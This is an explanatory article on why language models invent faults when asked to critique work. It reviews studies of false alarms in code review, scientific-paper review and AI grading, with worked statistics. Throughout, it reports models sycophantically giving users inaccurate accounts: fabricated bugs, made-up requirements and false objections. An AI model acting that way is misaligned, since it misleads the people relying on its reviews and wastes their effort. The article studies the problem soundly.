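# Hallucination in large language models: why requests for harsh criticism can produce invented errors, and what causes it

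## What hallucination is, and what counts as an invented criticism

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. A "hallucination" is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that the model presents as true. The best-known examples are made-up facts, such as citations of court cases that never took place. Models can also make up faults. When a user asks for severe criticism of a piece of work, the model may report an error that the work does not contain.

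Here is an illustration, which does not come from any study. A programmer needs a function that returns the largest number in a list, and under the requirement the list always holds at least one number. The programmer writes:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers[1:]:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function is correct. The programmer pastes it into a chatbot with the words "tear this apart", and the reply includes a specific complaint that sounds like an experienced reviewer's: the loop starts at the second element, so the function ignores the first one and gives the wrong answer for the list 9, 4, 2. The complaint is false. The loop does start at the second element, but the line above it has already stored the first element in `best`, so the function correctly returns 9 for that list.

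An invented criticism is a reported fault that the work under review does not have. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes an extreme real case in which more than 80 AI agents endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The request in the illustration is a harsh-critique prompt, which tells the model to be severe or to find what is wrong. Such prompts often contain a presupposition, something the request takes for granted. For example, "list the errors" presupposes that there are errors.

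### How a model produces text

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or other short strings of characters. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

D(t₁ … tₘ) = D(t₁) × D(t₂ | t₁) × … × D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

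To write a reply, the program picks the next token using these probabilities, which depend on the user's prompt and the text produced so far. It adds the token to the text and repeats. No step in this procedure checks the finished sentence against the facts.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus, which produces a base model. Post-training is all later training, including both fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs over others.

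A model is calibrated when the probability it gives to claims matches how often those claims are true. In the standard example, which Kalai and Vempala borrow, it rains on about 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, since a forecaster who gives the annual average every day is also calibrated.

Abstention means declining to answer, as in "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that always abstained would never hallucinate, though it would also fail at the basic job of modelling language. In a review, the closest equivalent to abstention is "I find no error", but that is wrong if there is an error, whereas "I don't know" makes no claim about the answer.

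Sycophancy is a shift in an answer toward what the user seems to believe or want, against the evidence. People usually associate it with flattery, but the definition also covers harsh criticism if a model reports faults because the user asked for them.

### Errors against the prompt and errors against the world

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and note that they have little in common with human hallucinations. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. This is an extrinsic hallucination, meaning one that contradicts the outside world or the training data, and a reader could not have detected the mistake from the prompt alone.

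They also asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, as the prompt itself shows. An error that contradicts the prompt is an intrinsic hallucination.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) draw the line slightly differently in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for measuring hallucination. They define an intrinsic hallucination as any output inconsistent with the input, including claims that the input merely fails to support, and an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the training data. Neither definition depends on whether the output is true. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where the games took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but still an intrinsic hallucination. A model whose training data ended in 2023 does not hallucinate, by their definition, when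 it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, because the outdated answer is consistent with its training data.

Invented criticism is usually intrinsic, because the reviewed text is in the prompt and contradicts the complaint, as the second line of the function does in the illustration. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence that this is the common pattern. It sorts 4,190 explanations that five models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2% of them, the stated fault was the program's logic. In 13.2% it was an error at a boundary, such as a "less than" that should have been "less than or equal to", and another 11.7% misread the requirement. Together these make up about 73% of the explanations, and all of them concern code or requirements that the model had been given.

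However, calling those 73% intrinsic is an inference. Jin and Chen did not match their categories to the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction, and many of the "logic error" complaints were too vague to test against a particular line. They also concede that some rejections may rest on a different but plausible reading of the requirement.

Some invented criticisms, however, cannot be refuted from the work alone. A model might dismiss a proof as unoriginal because of an earlier paper that does not exist, and reading the proof would not reveal this. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests models as reviewers of hardware designs in the language Verilog. In one case, a model rejected a correct design because it misapplied one of Verilog's rules about the width of numbers. To refute that complaint, a reader needs to know the rules of the language as well as the design.

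Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a system must make errors that can be checked against a supplied source, since in principle it could run the check and discard the failures. So a theory about facts missing from the training data does not by itself explain the complaint about `largest`. The check can still be difficult. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, a benchmark of hallucinated claims in scientific peer reviews, point out that verifying a single claim about a paper can mean combining evidence from its methods section, tables and appendices.

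### Which criticisms are invented

A criticism can be unwelcome without being invented. Four things are easy to confuse here, and the little function can illustrate each.

The clearest kind of invented criticism is a false statement about the text. For example, the complaint that `largest` ignores the first element is false, as reading the code shows.

A model can also invent a criticism by applying a requirement that nobody set. If it calls the function defective because it crashes on an empty list, but the requirement excludes empty lists, the crash is real and the alleged failure is made up. Jin and Chen found added requirements of this kind in 14.1% of the explanations. Mahmud also found them in hardware review, where models rejected correct designs over latency, reset style or coding conventions that the specification never mentioned. Researchers would classify these errors differently,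 though the label makes no difference to a user. *HalluLens* would call them intrinsic because the input does not support them, while the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps an older usage in which added content that the source cannot verify is extrinsic.

Whether a criticism is invented depends partly on how the model frames it. A model that says "The requirement doesn't cover empty lists, but you may want a check" has invented nothing. The line between real and invented criticism is also less clear for an essay than for a function with a written requirement, because readers of essays always bring some standards of their own.

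Criticism that presents a matter of taste as a defect is harder to classify. The model might object that `best` is a poor name for a variable, or that the programmer should have used Python's built-in `max`. Reasonable programmers disagree about such things, and no fact in the prompt would settle the question. For this reason, Lin and colleagues leave tone and subjective judgement out of their definition. They count a claim in a review as hallucinated only if the paper contradicts it or does not support it.

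Finally, a flaw can be real but trivial. If the function had a comment with a spelling mistake, a model that reported it would be tedious but correct. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific papers to see which ones AI reviewers would catch, and they included typos among the subtle errors. Their scoring counts reporting a planted typo as a success. A reviewer that called the typo fatal to the paper would be wrong about its importance, but importance is much harder to score than whether the typo exists.

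A criticism is clearly invented only if it makes a false statement about the text or applies a standard that nobody set. Including complaints about taste and trivia would inflate the count of hallucinations. That risk is small in Jin and Chen's data, where complaints about style, efficiency and numerical precision made up only a small fraction of the explanations, but it is probably larger for prose. Zubeldia and colleagues judged complaints about whole papers and labelled "ambiguous" those they could neither confirm nor call false.

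### A practitioner's account

In *Hallucinated scepticism* (Lawyers Weekly, July 2026), Yule Guttenbeil, principal of the law firm Attune Legal, writes that he regularly asks AI systems to attack his strongest documents. "Almost every time", he says, the weaknesses they report are manufactured. Some are objections that the document has already answered. Others are points that the same reply praised under "strengths" and then listed again as flaws. He calls the result the "cousin" of the fabricated case citation, and thinks it is harder to catch because a fabricated weakness has no case name to look up.

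This is one user's account, with no transcripts or counts. Guttenbeil also wrote the documents and judged for himself whether the criticisms were valid. An author can easily believe he has answered an objection when a neutral reader would find the answer thin. The claim that a document doesn't address an objection is false if the document does address it, but the claim that its answer is weak is an opinion and could be correct. The strengths recycled as weaknesses are better evidence, because a reader could spot the conflict within the reply without relying on the author's opinion of his own work. But the same feature can be a strength in one respect and a weakness in another.

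Guttenbeil also reports that, when he pushed back, the models produced admissions that they had framed strengths as weaknesses and imitated a critique. These admissions are weak evidence that the criticisms were invented, because they came after he had rejected the criticisms and pointed out their errors, and he describes three to five rounds of such pressure as his normal method. A sycophantic model would retract its criticisms under that pressure whether they were invented or sound. Suppose, for illustration, that a model under pressure retracts 95% of its invented criticisms and 90% of its sound ones. A retraction then multiplies the odds that the criticism was invented by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

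A more informative test would be to press the model equally hard on criticisms already known to be sound and see whether it retracts those too. Guttenbeil describes no such test. The model's account of how it produced the critique is also generated text, and the article includes no check of it. Comparing the complaint with the document itself provides better evidence.

### False alarms and misses

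Measuring the problem requires work whose quality the researchers already know. A reviewer, human or machine, can then be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| Work under review | Reviewer reports a fault | Reviewer reports no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Has a fault | Correct detection | Miss |
| Has no fault | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Suppose a reviewer scores the strength of the evidence against each piece of work as *s*, and reports a fault whenever *s* exceeds a threshold *t*. The false-alarm rate is the probability that *s* > *t* when the work is correct, and the miss rate is the probability that *s* ≤ *t* when the work is faulty. Lowering *t* produces fewer misses and more false alarms, even if the reviewer is no better at telling correct work from faulty work. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret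 without the miss rate.

Papers use "false positive" and "false negative" in opposite ways, so readers of the originals will need to check how each one defines them. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the "positive" class, so rejecting correct code is a false negative. Zubeldia and colleagues count a false report on a paper without planted errors as a false positive.

| Source | Name for a false alarm | Name for a miss | False-alarm rate is a share of |
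|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | False negative | False positive | All correct programs |
| Mahmud | False rejection | False acceptance | All correct designs |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | False positive | Undetected error | All faults reported on papers without planted errors |

The last column matters as much as the names. Zubeldia and colleagues divide false reports by all reported faults, so their rate can rise even when the number of false reports falls. When they gave GPT-5.5 a longer and more structured prompt for machine-learning papers, its false reports fell from 12 to 9, but its total reports fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

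Invented criticism can also fall in the "correct detection" cell. A reviewer usually gives a verdict and a rationale, which explains the verdict, and the verdict can be right even when the rationale is invented. Mahmud checked for this with LLM judges, which are language models used to grade or review work, and a person then reviewed every rationale the judges had marked as spurious. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both correctly rejected a faulty design whose reset was wrong, but neither mentioned the reset and both blamed a construct that the language allows. A score based on verdicts alone would have counted both reviews as correct.

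## How often models find faults in correct code

Code is the best material for measuring invented criticism because tests can show whether a program works without relying on a reviewer's opinion. A test gives the program an input and checks for the output that the requirement calls for. For the function `largest`, one test might supply the list 9, 4, 2 and expect 9. If a program passes a thorough set of tests and a model still calls it defective, the model is almost certainly wrong. Essays and contracts have no comparable tests, so people usually check one reviewer's judgment against another's.

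Not every set of tests is thorough, however. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, checked the tests in CoderEval, a collection of 460 Java and Python programming problems, before using it to study models as judges. In 59 problems, the official solution failed its own tests. In another 27, a function that was empty or just returned a placeholder such as zero passed them. The team discarded all 86 problems, leaving 374.

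### Jin and Chen's experiment

Jin and Chen took more than 700 short Python tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. They paired each task's written requirement with two programs, one correct and one with a known bug, such as a wrong operator or a missing step. They asked five models whether each program met its requirement. The models saw only the requirement and the code, with no tests to run.

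Each model reviewed the programs under three prompts. Under the verdict-only prompt, the model was to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the code met the requirement. Under the explanation prompt, it had to give a yes-or-no verdict followed by a brief reason. Under the repair prompt, it had to give a verdict and, if the verdict was "no", explain the problem by pointing to particular lines or behaviours and then write a corrected program.

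The table shows false-alarm rates (which Jin and Chen call "false negative" rates) as percentages. Each cell lists the rates for the verdict-only, explanation and repair prompts, in that order.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 35.9 → 74.1 → 87.9 | 35.0 → 45.0 → 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 58.5 → 55.7 → 62.3 | 40.0 → 40.0 → 50.0 |
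| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 34.7 → 35.1 → 39.6 | 25.0 → 22.5 → 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 74.7 → 91.9 → 88.2 | 52.5 → 87.5 → 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 60.9 → 47.8 → 74.3 | 40.0 → 32.5 → 62.5 |

Even with the verdict-only prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs in each collection. GPT-4o's results changed the most as the prompts grew longer. On MBPP, it wrongly rejected 184 correct programs with the verdict-only prompt and 451 with the repair prompt. Its miss rate fell from 2.4% to zero on HumanEval and from 3.7% to about zero on MBPP. Across these two collections, the repair prompt led to about 23 fewer misses and 344 more false alarms than the verdict-only prompt.

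Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a milder form of the same trade-off. Its false alarms on HumanEval rose by about ten percentage points, while its misses fell from 2.4% to 0.6%. On MBPP it already rejected 58.5% of correct programs with the verdict-only prompt, which left less room for an increase. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the explanation prompt slightly lowered false alarms on two collections and slightly raised them on the third, and the repair prompt raised them by 5 to 9 points compared with the verdict-only prompt. Gemini also missed more bugs than GPT-4o or Claude did, including 22.5% of the faulty QuixBugs programs with the verdict-only prompt.

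Having to explain its verdict made Mistral Small 3.1 more lenient, so explanations don't always make models harsher. Its false alarms fell on all three collections, and its misses on HumanEval more than doubled, from 6.7% to 14.6%.

The table covers 15 combinations of model and collection. Adding a request for an explanation raised the false-alarm rate in eight of them, lowered it in six and left one unchanged. The repair prompt produced a higher rate than the verdict-only prompt in all 15. So the request for a fix looks like the more reliable cause of false alarms, although Jin and Chen did not try a prompt that asked for a fix without an explanation.

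Jin and Chen report a second set of baseline rates for the repair prompt, from a separate trial of a filter that removes false alarms, and some differ noticeably from the first set. Claude's false-alarm rate on HumanEval is 36.0% in the first set and 46.0% in the second. Gemini's rates on the three collections are 25.0%, 30.1% and 20.0% in the second set, all slightly below its original verdict-only rates, so its apparent increase under the repair prompt may be noise. For the other four models, the repair prompt still produces more false alarms than the verdict-only prompt on every collection.

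The prompts ask for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. Because a model writes its reply in order, the explanation cannot influence a verdict that comes before it. If GPT-4o kept to the requested order, the request for an explanation was enough to change its verdicts on correct programs before it had written any explanation.

Jin and Chen suggest that longer prompts make some models more conservative, which amounts to a lower threshold for reporting faults. They also raise the possibility that a longer prompt implies different criteria. A model that has to justify and repair code might start judging it against best practice or efficiency, even though the question is still whether the code meets the requirement.

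### The reasons models gave

When a model rejects a correct program, the fault it describes is not real. In nearly half of the 4,190 explanations that Jin and Chen sorted, the model blamed the program's logic. Often it said only that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, without giving an input that would make the program return the wrong answer. Such a complaint is hard to refute quickly, because the reader has to work through the whole program to see that nothing is missing.

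Most of the rest are added requirements, boundary errors and misreadings of the specification. Together with the logic errors, these make up 87.2% of the total. The complaint that `largest` skips the first element of the list would count as a boundary error.

The same four groups were the most common for all five models, but in different proportions. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, accounted for 217 of the 589 added requirements. GPT-4o was relatively prone to boundary complaints, making 169 of the 553. The percentages pool all five models, so models that rejected more programs count for more. A single program can appear up to ten times, since five models each reviewed it under two prompts that asked for reasons.

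Some explanations contradicted their verdicts. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare each verdict with its explanation, with instructions to ignore whether the code was correct. GPT-4o labelled 61 of its own reviews as contradictory, and in 93% of those the verdict was "no" but the explanation described the program as correct. It labelled 147 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's reviews as contradictory, and in 88% of those the verdict was "yes" but the explanation described a fault, so Gemini's explanations reported faults more often than its verdicts did.

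These contradictions account for only a small part of the false alarms. Across all three collections and both prompts, GPT-4o rejected a program while praising it in fewer than 60 cases, but it produced 451 false alarms on MBPP with the repair prompt alone. In most false alarms, then, the invented fault was consistent with the verdict.

Jin and Chen also looked at the explanations models gave when they correctly rejected a buggy program. The explanations nearly always described the symptom correctly, but this is easy because the symptom is often just that the program gives the wrong output. The explanations were less often right about the type of bug. GPT-4o's explanations matched the recorded type in 59% of cases on HumanEval, 71% on MBPP and 58% on QuixBugs.

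Those figures probably exaggerate how often the diagnosis was wrong. In the example that Jin and Chen print, a function for counting digits has a loop that stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model correctly said that the loop should continue to 0, but it described the problem as missing logic, while the dataset records it as a wrong value. The explanation therefore counted as a mismatch, although a programmer could have used it to fix the bug.

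### How many of the reported faults would be real

Jin and Chen's dataset contains one faulty program for every correct one. In everyday code review, faulty functions are probably a minority, and this makes a model's complaints much less reliable. If *p* is the share of functions that are faulty, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged functions that really have a fault is

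p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Suppose GPT-4o reviews 1,000 functions, of which 100 are faulty, with the error rates it had on MBPP. With the verdict-only prompt, it misses 3.7% of the faulty functions and flags the other 96 or so. It also flags 35.9% of the 900 correct functions, or about 323. Only 23% of the 419 flagged functions are actually faulty.

| Prompt | Faulty functions flagged | Correct functions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
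|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 96 | 323 | 23% |
| Explanation | 100 | 667 | 13% |
| Repair | about 100 | 791 | 11% |

With the repair prompt, a flag from GPT-4o barely raises the chance that a function is faulty. Of the functions it flags, 11% are faulty, compared with 10% if the company picked functions at random. Each false flag comes with a specific explanation and a proposed fix, and somebody has to spend time finding out that the function was already correct.

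The model's approval is far more informative than its rejection. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o accepts about 581 of the functions, and only about four of those are faulty. On these figures, a company could reasonably use the model to decide which functions need less attention, but it would need to check a rejection before treating it as evidence of a bug.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of functions are faulty. If half were faulty, as in the dataset, 73% of the flags would be real with the verdict-only prompt and 57% with the explanation prompt. If only 1% were faulty, fewer than 3% of the flags would be real with either prompt. The calculation also assumes that GPT-4o makes errors at the same rates on the company's code as on MBPP, which nobody has shown.

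### What the experiment leaves open

All three of Jin and Chen's prompts ask a neutral question and let the model answer "yes". The experiment therefore shows that models invent faults even when they aren't told to be harsh, and that asking for explanations and fixes can make this worse. It does not measure how much further the rate would rise if a user asked for harsh criticism. Jin and Chen also used only one wording for each type of prompt, and they acknowledge that small changes in phrasing could change the results.

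Another limitation is the age of the models. The newest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Companies can also change the models behind their services without changing the names. The rates therefore describe particular systems at a particular time and should not be applied to models released in 2026. However, newer models did not always do better within the experiment. With the verdict-only prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected far more correct MBPP programs than the older GPT-4o did.

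Some of the supposedly correct programs may also be open to dispute, since, as Jin and Chen concede, a requirement can have more than one reading. This could matter most for MBPP, which often describes a task in a single sentence. For example, a request to "find the shared elements of two lists" doesn't specify whether an element that appears twice in both lists should appear twice in the answer. If a model rejects the reference solution because it drops duplicates, it has interpreted the request differently, which is hard to call a hallucination. All five models had higher verdict-only false-alarm rates on MBPP than on HumanEval, as one would expect if vague requirements were part of the problem.

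Disputed solutions cannot easily explain the differences between prompts. GPT-4o reviewed the same MBPP programs against the same requirements with each prompt, yet its rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. A longer prompt might lead it to read the requirements more strictly, but the prompt would still be causing the extra rejections.

Finally, the programs are short and self-contained. In large commercial codebases, a function may depend on others that the reviewer cannot see. Without that context, models could raise more false alarms by flagging problems that other code already handles, or miss more bugs that arise from how parts of the code interact.

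### Studies that found more misses or fewer false alarms

Models can be more likely to accept wrong code than to reject correct code. Crupi and colleagues asked eight models to judge 2,686 functions, some written by people and some by the same eight models. The best judge was GPT-4-turbo, which is older than any of the models in Jin and Chen's experiment. In Java, it accepted 50% of the functions that failed their tests and rejected 28% of those that passed. The pattern reversed in Python, where it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones.

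Part of the contrast with Jin and Chen may come from the kind of bug. Most of Jin and Chen's faulty programs contain a deliberately inserted bug, whereas Crupi and colleagues' faulty functions are models' failed attempts to write correct code. Crupi and colleagues also inserted bugs into correct functions that GPT-4-turbo had accepted, and GPT-4-turbo flagged at least 88% of the altered versions. This suggests that inserted bugs are easier to spot than natural ones. If so, Jin and Chen's very low miss rates are optimistic for real code, where an even smaller share of the reported faults would be genuine.

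In the same test, Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and rewrote them without changing what they did, for example by renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo then wrongly rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some reversals may be random variation between runs. Some rewrites also added a useless statement that a reviewer could fairly dislike, but the model had to judge whether the function met its requirement, which a useless statement does not affect.

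GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of all the correct Java functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code is less natural to a model than model-written code. Another possible explanation is that models tend to solve only the easier problems, so their correct functions are also easier to judge.

To learn why the judges erred, Crupi and colleagues read a random sample of 15 wrong rejections for each model. They attributed 33% to hallucination, where the model criticised statements that were not in the function or said the function lacked features it had. In another 19%, the model misunderstood what a statement did. Jin and Chen used different categories, but both analyses found many complaints that a reader could refute from the code itself.

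They also compared a prompt that asked for a rationale with one that did not, and the models' overall agreement with the tests barely changed. Overall agreement can stay the same while false alarms rise and misses fall, so this result does not show whether asking for a rationale made the models stricter. It therefore need not conflict with Jin and Chen's results for GPT-4o.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters as judges of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. The three best judges were right about 89% of the time, and in roughly 60–65% of their errors they accepted a wrong answer. That range is a share of all errors, so it does not directly give the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers rejected. Suppose a judge makes 100 errors on 1,000 answers, 800 of which are correct, and 62 of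 those errors are accepting wrong answers. It has accepted 31% of the wrong answers and rejected about 5% of the correct ones.

The task was also much easier than reviewing code. Laddha and colleagues gave each judge the reference answer, so it could often reach a verdict by comparing two answers. Jin and Chen's models had to work out what a program did and whether that satisfied a description, which leaves more room for invented faults. The difference between the two results may therefore come more from the tasks than from the models.

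Laddha and colleagues also tested an instruction closer to a harsh prompt, which gave the judge a "Strict" persona. When Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, could reason at length, this persona cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% because it rejected more correct answers. When the same model had to answer within ten tokens, its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The accuracy of the larger Qwen3-14B changed by less than 0.2 points in either case. A strict persona alone can therefore cause many false alarms in one model and hardly any in another, at least when the model is given the right answer.

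False alarms also varied widely between models in a small study of database queries. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) tested five models on 90 queries written for a made-up film database. Of these, 75 contained deliberate errors, such as a person who "likes to eat" a film, and 15 were correct. Each model had to explain every query and mention anything wrong with it. DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged seven of the 15 correct queries (47%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged five (33%) and o1-preview flagged one (7%). OpenAI's o3-mini and the reasoning model that DeepSeek offers online flagged none.

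With only 15 correct queries, these differences were not statistically significant. Even a model that flagged none of them could have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 20%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. All five models date from early 2025 or before.

The online DeepSeek model and o1-preview raised few false alarms but still found 89% and 88% of the inserted errors, so they were not simply reluctant to report faults. DeepSeek-R1 70B raised the most false alarms but found only 68%. A model that is better at telling correct queries from faulty ones can raise fewer false alarms and also miss fewer errors.

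Pusch and colleagues also describe an unusually clear type of invented criticism, in which a model sometimes reported that a word in the query was misspelled and then recommended replacing it with the same spelling. They ignored these remarks when scoring the models' summaries because they considered them unlikely to mislead anyone.

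## Invented faults in papers, security reports and a model's own answers

A scientific paper has no test suite, so if a model reports a gap in a proof, someone with the right training has to read the proof and decide whether the gap is there. Many researchers avoid this work by planting an error in a paper and checking whether a model finds it. This method measures how often models miss errors, but it doesn't measure false alarms unless somebody also checks the other faults that the model reports.

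### Errors planted in papers

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors in machine-learning papers that had passed peer review. They had a model list a paper's main claims and then rewrite passages so that one claim no longer held. They discarded an error as too easy if the same model could find it in a fresh session. This left 713 papers with one planted error each. Five models read the papers and flagged up to ten passages in each as wrong, starting with the most serious.

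| Model | Planted error ranked first | Planted error among first ten | Average passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

The detection rates are low partly by design, because the filtering removed the easy errors. The last column is more relevant to invented criticism. GPT 5 returned more than eight passages per paper, and in 61% of the papers none of them pointed to the planted error. Xi and colleagues did not score whether the other complaints were false. Some may describe real flaws that the peer reviewers missed, and several may concern the same problem.

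However, the planted errors were meant to invalidate a main claim, so they should usually have ranked near the top. GPT 5 ranked something else first in 91% of the papers. Many of those top-ranked complaints were probably false or ranked too high, though this was not measured.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten papers, acknowledges the same gap. It measures recall, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, but has no data on false alarms. It reports that running many papers through these models produces "illogical or fake errors" that users have to push back on, but it gives no count. Experts would have to check every reported fault to measure precision, the share of reported faults that are real.

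### Checking the other reported faults

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 real errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Ten models had to list and locate every error in each paper. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. These rates imply that o3 reported roughly 315 faults in each run, or about four per paper, of which about 19 matched a known error.

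Some of the other 94% may have been real errors, because Son and colleagues counted every fault outside their list as false, and a paper can contain errors that nobody has acknowledged. To see how much this mattered, they asked experts to examine the faults that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reported in selected papers. The experts found only one genuine error missing from the list, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres.

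One of o3's false complaints shows why such claims are hard to check. In a materials-science paper, the best concentration of an acid was 0.006–0.016 M in the final mixture, while the instructions for the experiments gave its concentration before mixing, 0.2 M. The model's complaint was that these figures were inconsistent and that this undermined the paper's result. The paper never showed the calculation that connects them, so a reader had to work out the dilution to see that the complaint was false.

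o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fault with only one section of a mathematics paper, the one section that the paper's real error did not affect. o3 claimed that the paper misquoted an established theorem there, but the expert found no mistake. Son and colleagues point out that the theorem rarely appears online in the form the paper used, and that recognising this form as equivalent to the usual one takes specialist knowledge.

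Zubeldia and colleagues obtained much better results with newer systems and a different way of counting. They gave AI reviewers papers with no planted errors and had a panel judge each reported fault. GPT-5.5 reported 131 faults in 15 machine-learning papers, and the panel called 12 of them clearly false. Under SPOT's scoring rule, all 131 would have counted as false, because none matched a planted error. The scoring rule may explain much of the gap between the two studies, although the models had also improved.

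Even a low false-positive rate can leave most authors with a false criticism to refute. Under that prompt, GPT-5.5 reported about nine faults per paper, and an average of 0.8 were clearly false. The number of invented faults may be higher, since the panel classed some complaints as ambiguous. Three single models with structured prompts did worse, with false-positive rates of 11.5% to 22.7% on the machine-learning papers.

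The invented faults were most common in mathematical complaints. Across the leading systems, the panel rejected 67% of the mathematical complaints about machine-learning papers and 30% of those about astrophysics papers, but 3% of complaints about general issues. One likely reason is that a mathematical complaint makes a definite claim that can be wrong, whereas a remark that a paper should test more cases is nearly always defensible. A system can therefore have a low overall rate of rejected complaints and still be unreliable on the ones that would do the most damage if they were true.

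False claims that a proof or argument was wrong were also among the most frequent complaints about a Google reviewing tool. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, offered the tool to authors submitting to two computer-science conferences, STOC and ICML. It reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors answered a survey. More than 90% found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at STOC, the more mathematical conference, and 64.8% at ICML called it mostly or entirely grounded in fact.

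The survey doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Authors judged criticism of their own work, those who answered may differ from those who didn't, and Google was evaluating its own product. The tool also found real errors. In the survey, 11.6% of the STOC authors and 35.4% of the ICML authors said it had found a problem in their theory that took more than an hour to fix.

A later version of the tool found 89.7% of 29 mathematical errors taken from SPOT, while a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2%. These figures show that recall has improved quickly, but Jayaram and colleagues used a more lenient grader than SPOT's and reported no precision for this test.

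Repeated reviews can increase the number of false alarms. Suppose each run reports ten possible faults and has a 10% chance of finding a critical one. After ten runs, a person would have to check about 100 reported faults to find one critical error. The tool therefore merges duplicate complaints and searches the web for signs of invention, such as a theorem that doesn't exist.

### Recognising a false criticism

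In a different kind of experiment, researchers supply the criticism and a model judges it. For *HalluPeer*, Lin and colleagues collected 38,063 reviews of 12,000 papers from two machine-learning conferences. They had a model rewrite individual review sentences to misdescribe the paper, for example by changing a number. The false claims fall into nine classes.

The table gives two models' F1 scores for naming the class of a false sentence. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned the second model on altered reviews.

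| Class | What is wrong with the claim | GPT-5.2 | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Gives a figure that differs from the paper's | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Entity | Names the wrong thing, such as another dataset | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| False concatenation | Wrongly combines facts about different things | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Attribution failure | Credits the wrong source, or none | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Overgeneralization | Goes further than the evidence allows | 0.23 | 0.79 |
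| Reasoning error | Draws an unsupported conclusion | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Hyperbole | Exaggerates something true | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| Temporal | Gets the time or certainty wrong, as in "will" for "might" | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Context-based meaning | Misinterprets a word or phrase | 0.19 | 0.82 |

Naming the type of error is harder than noticing that something is false. GPT-5.2 was right 80% of the time when judging whether a single sentence was false, but only 58% of the time when judging whether a whole review contained a false claim, which is not much better than guessing.

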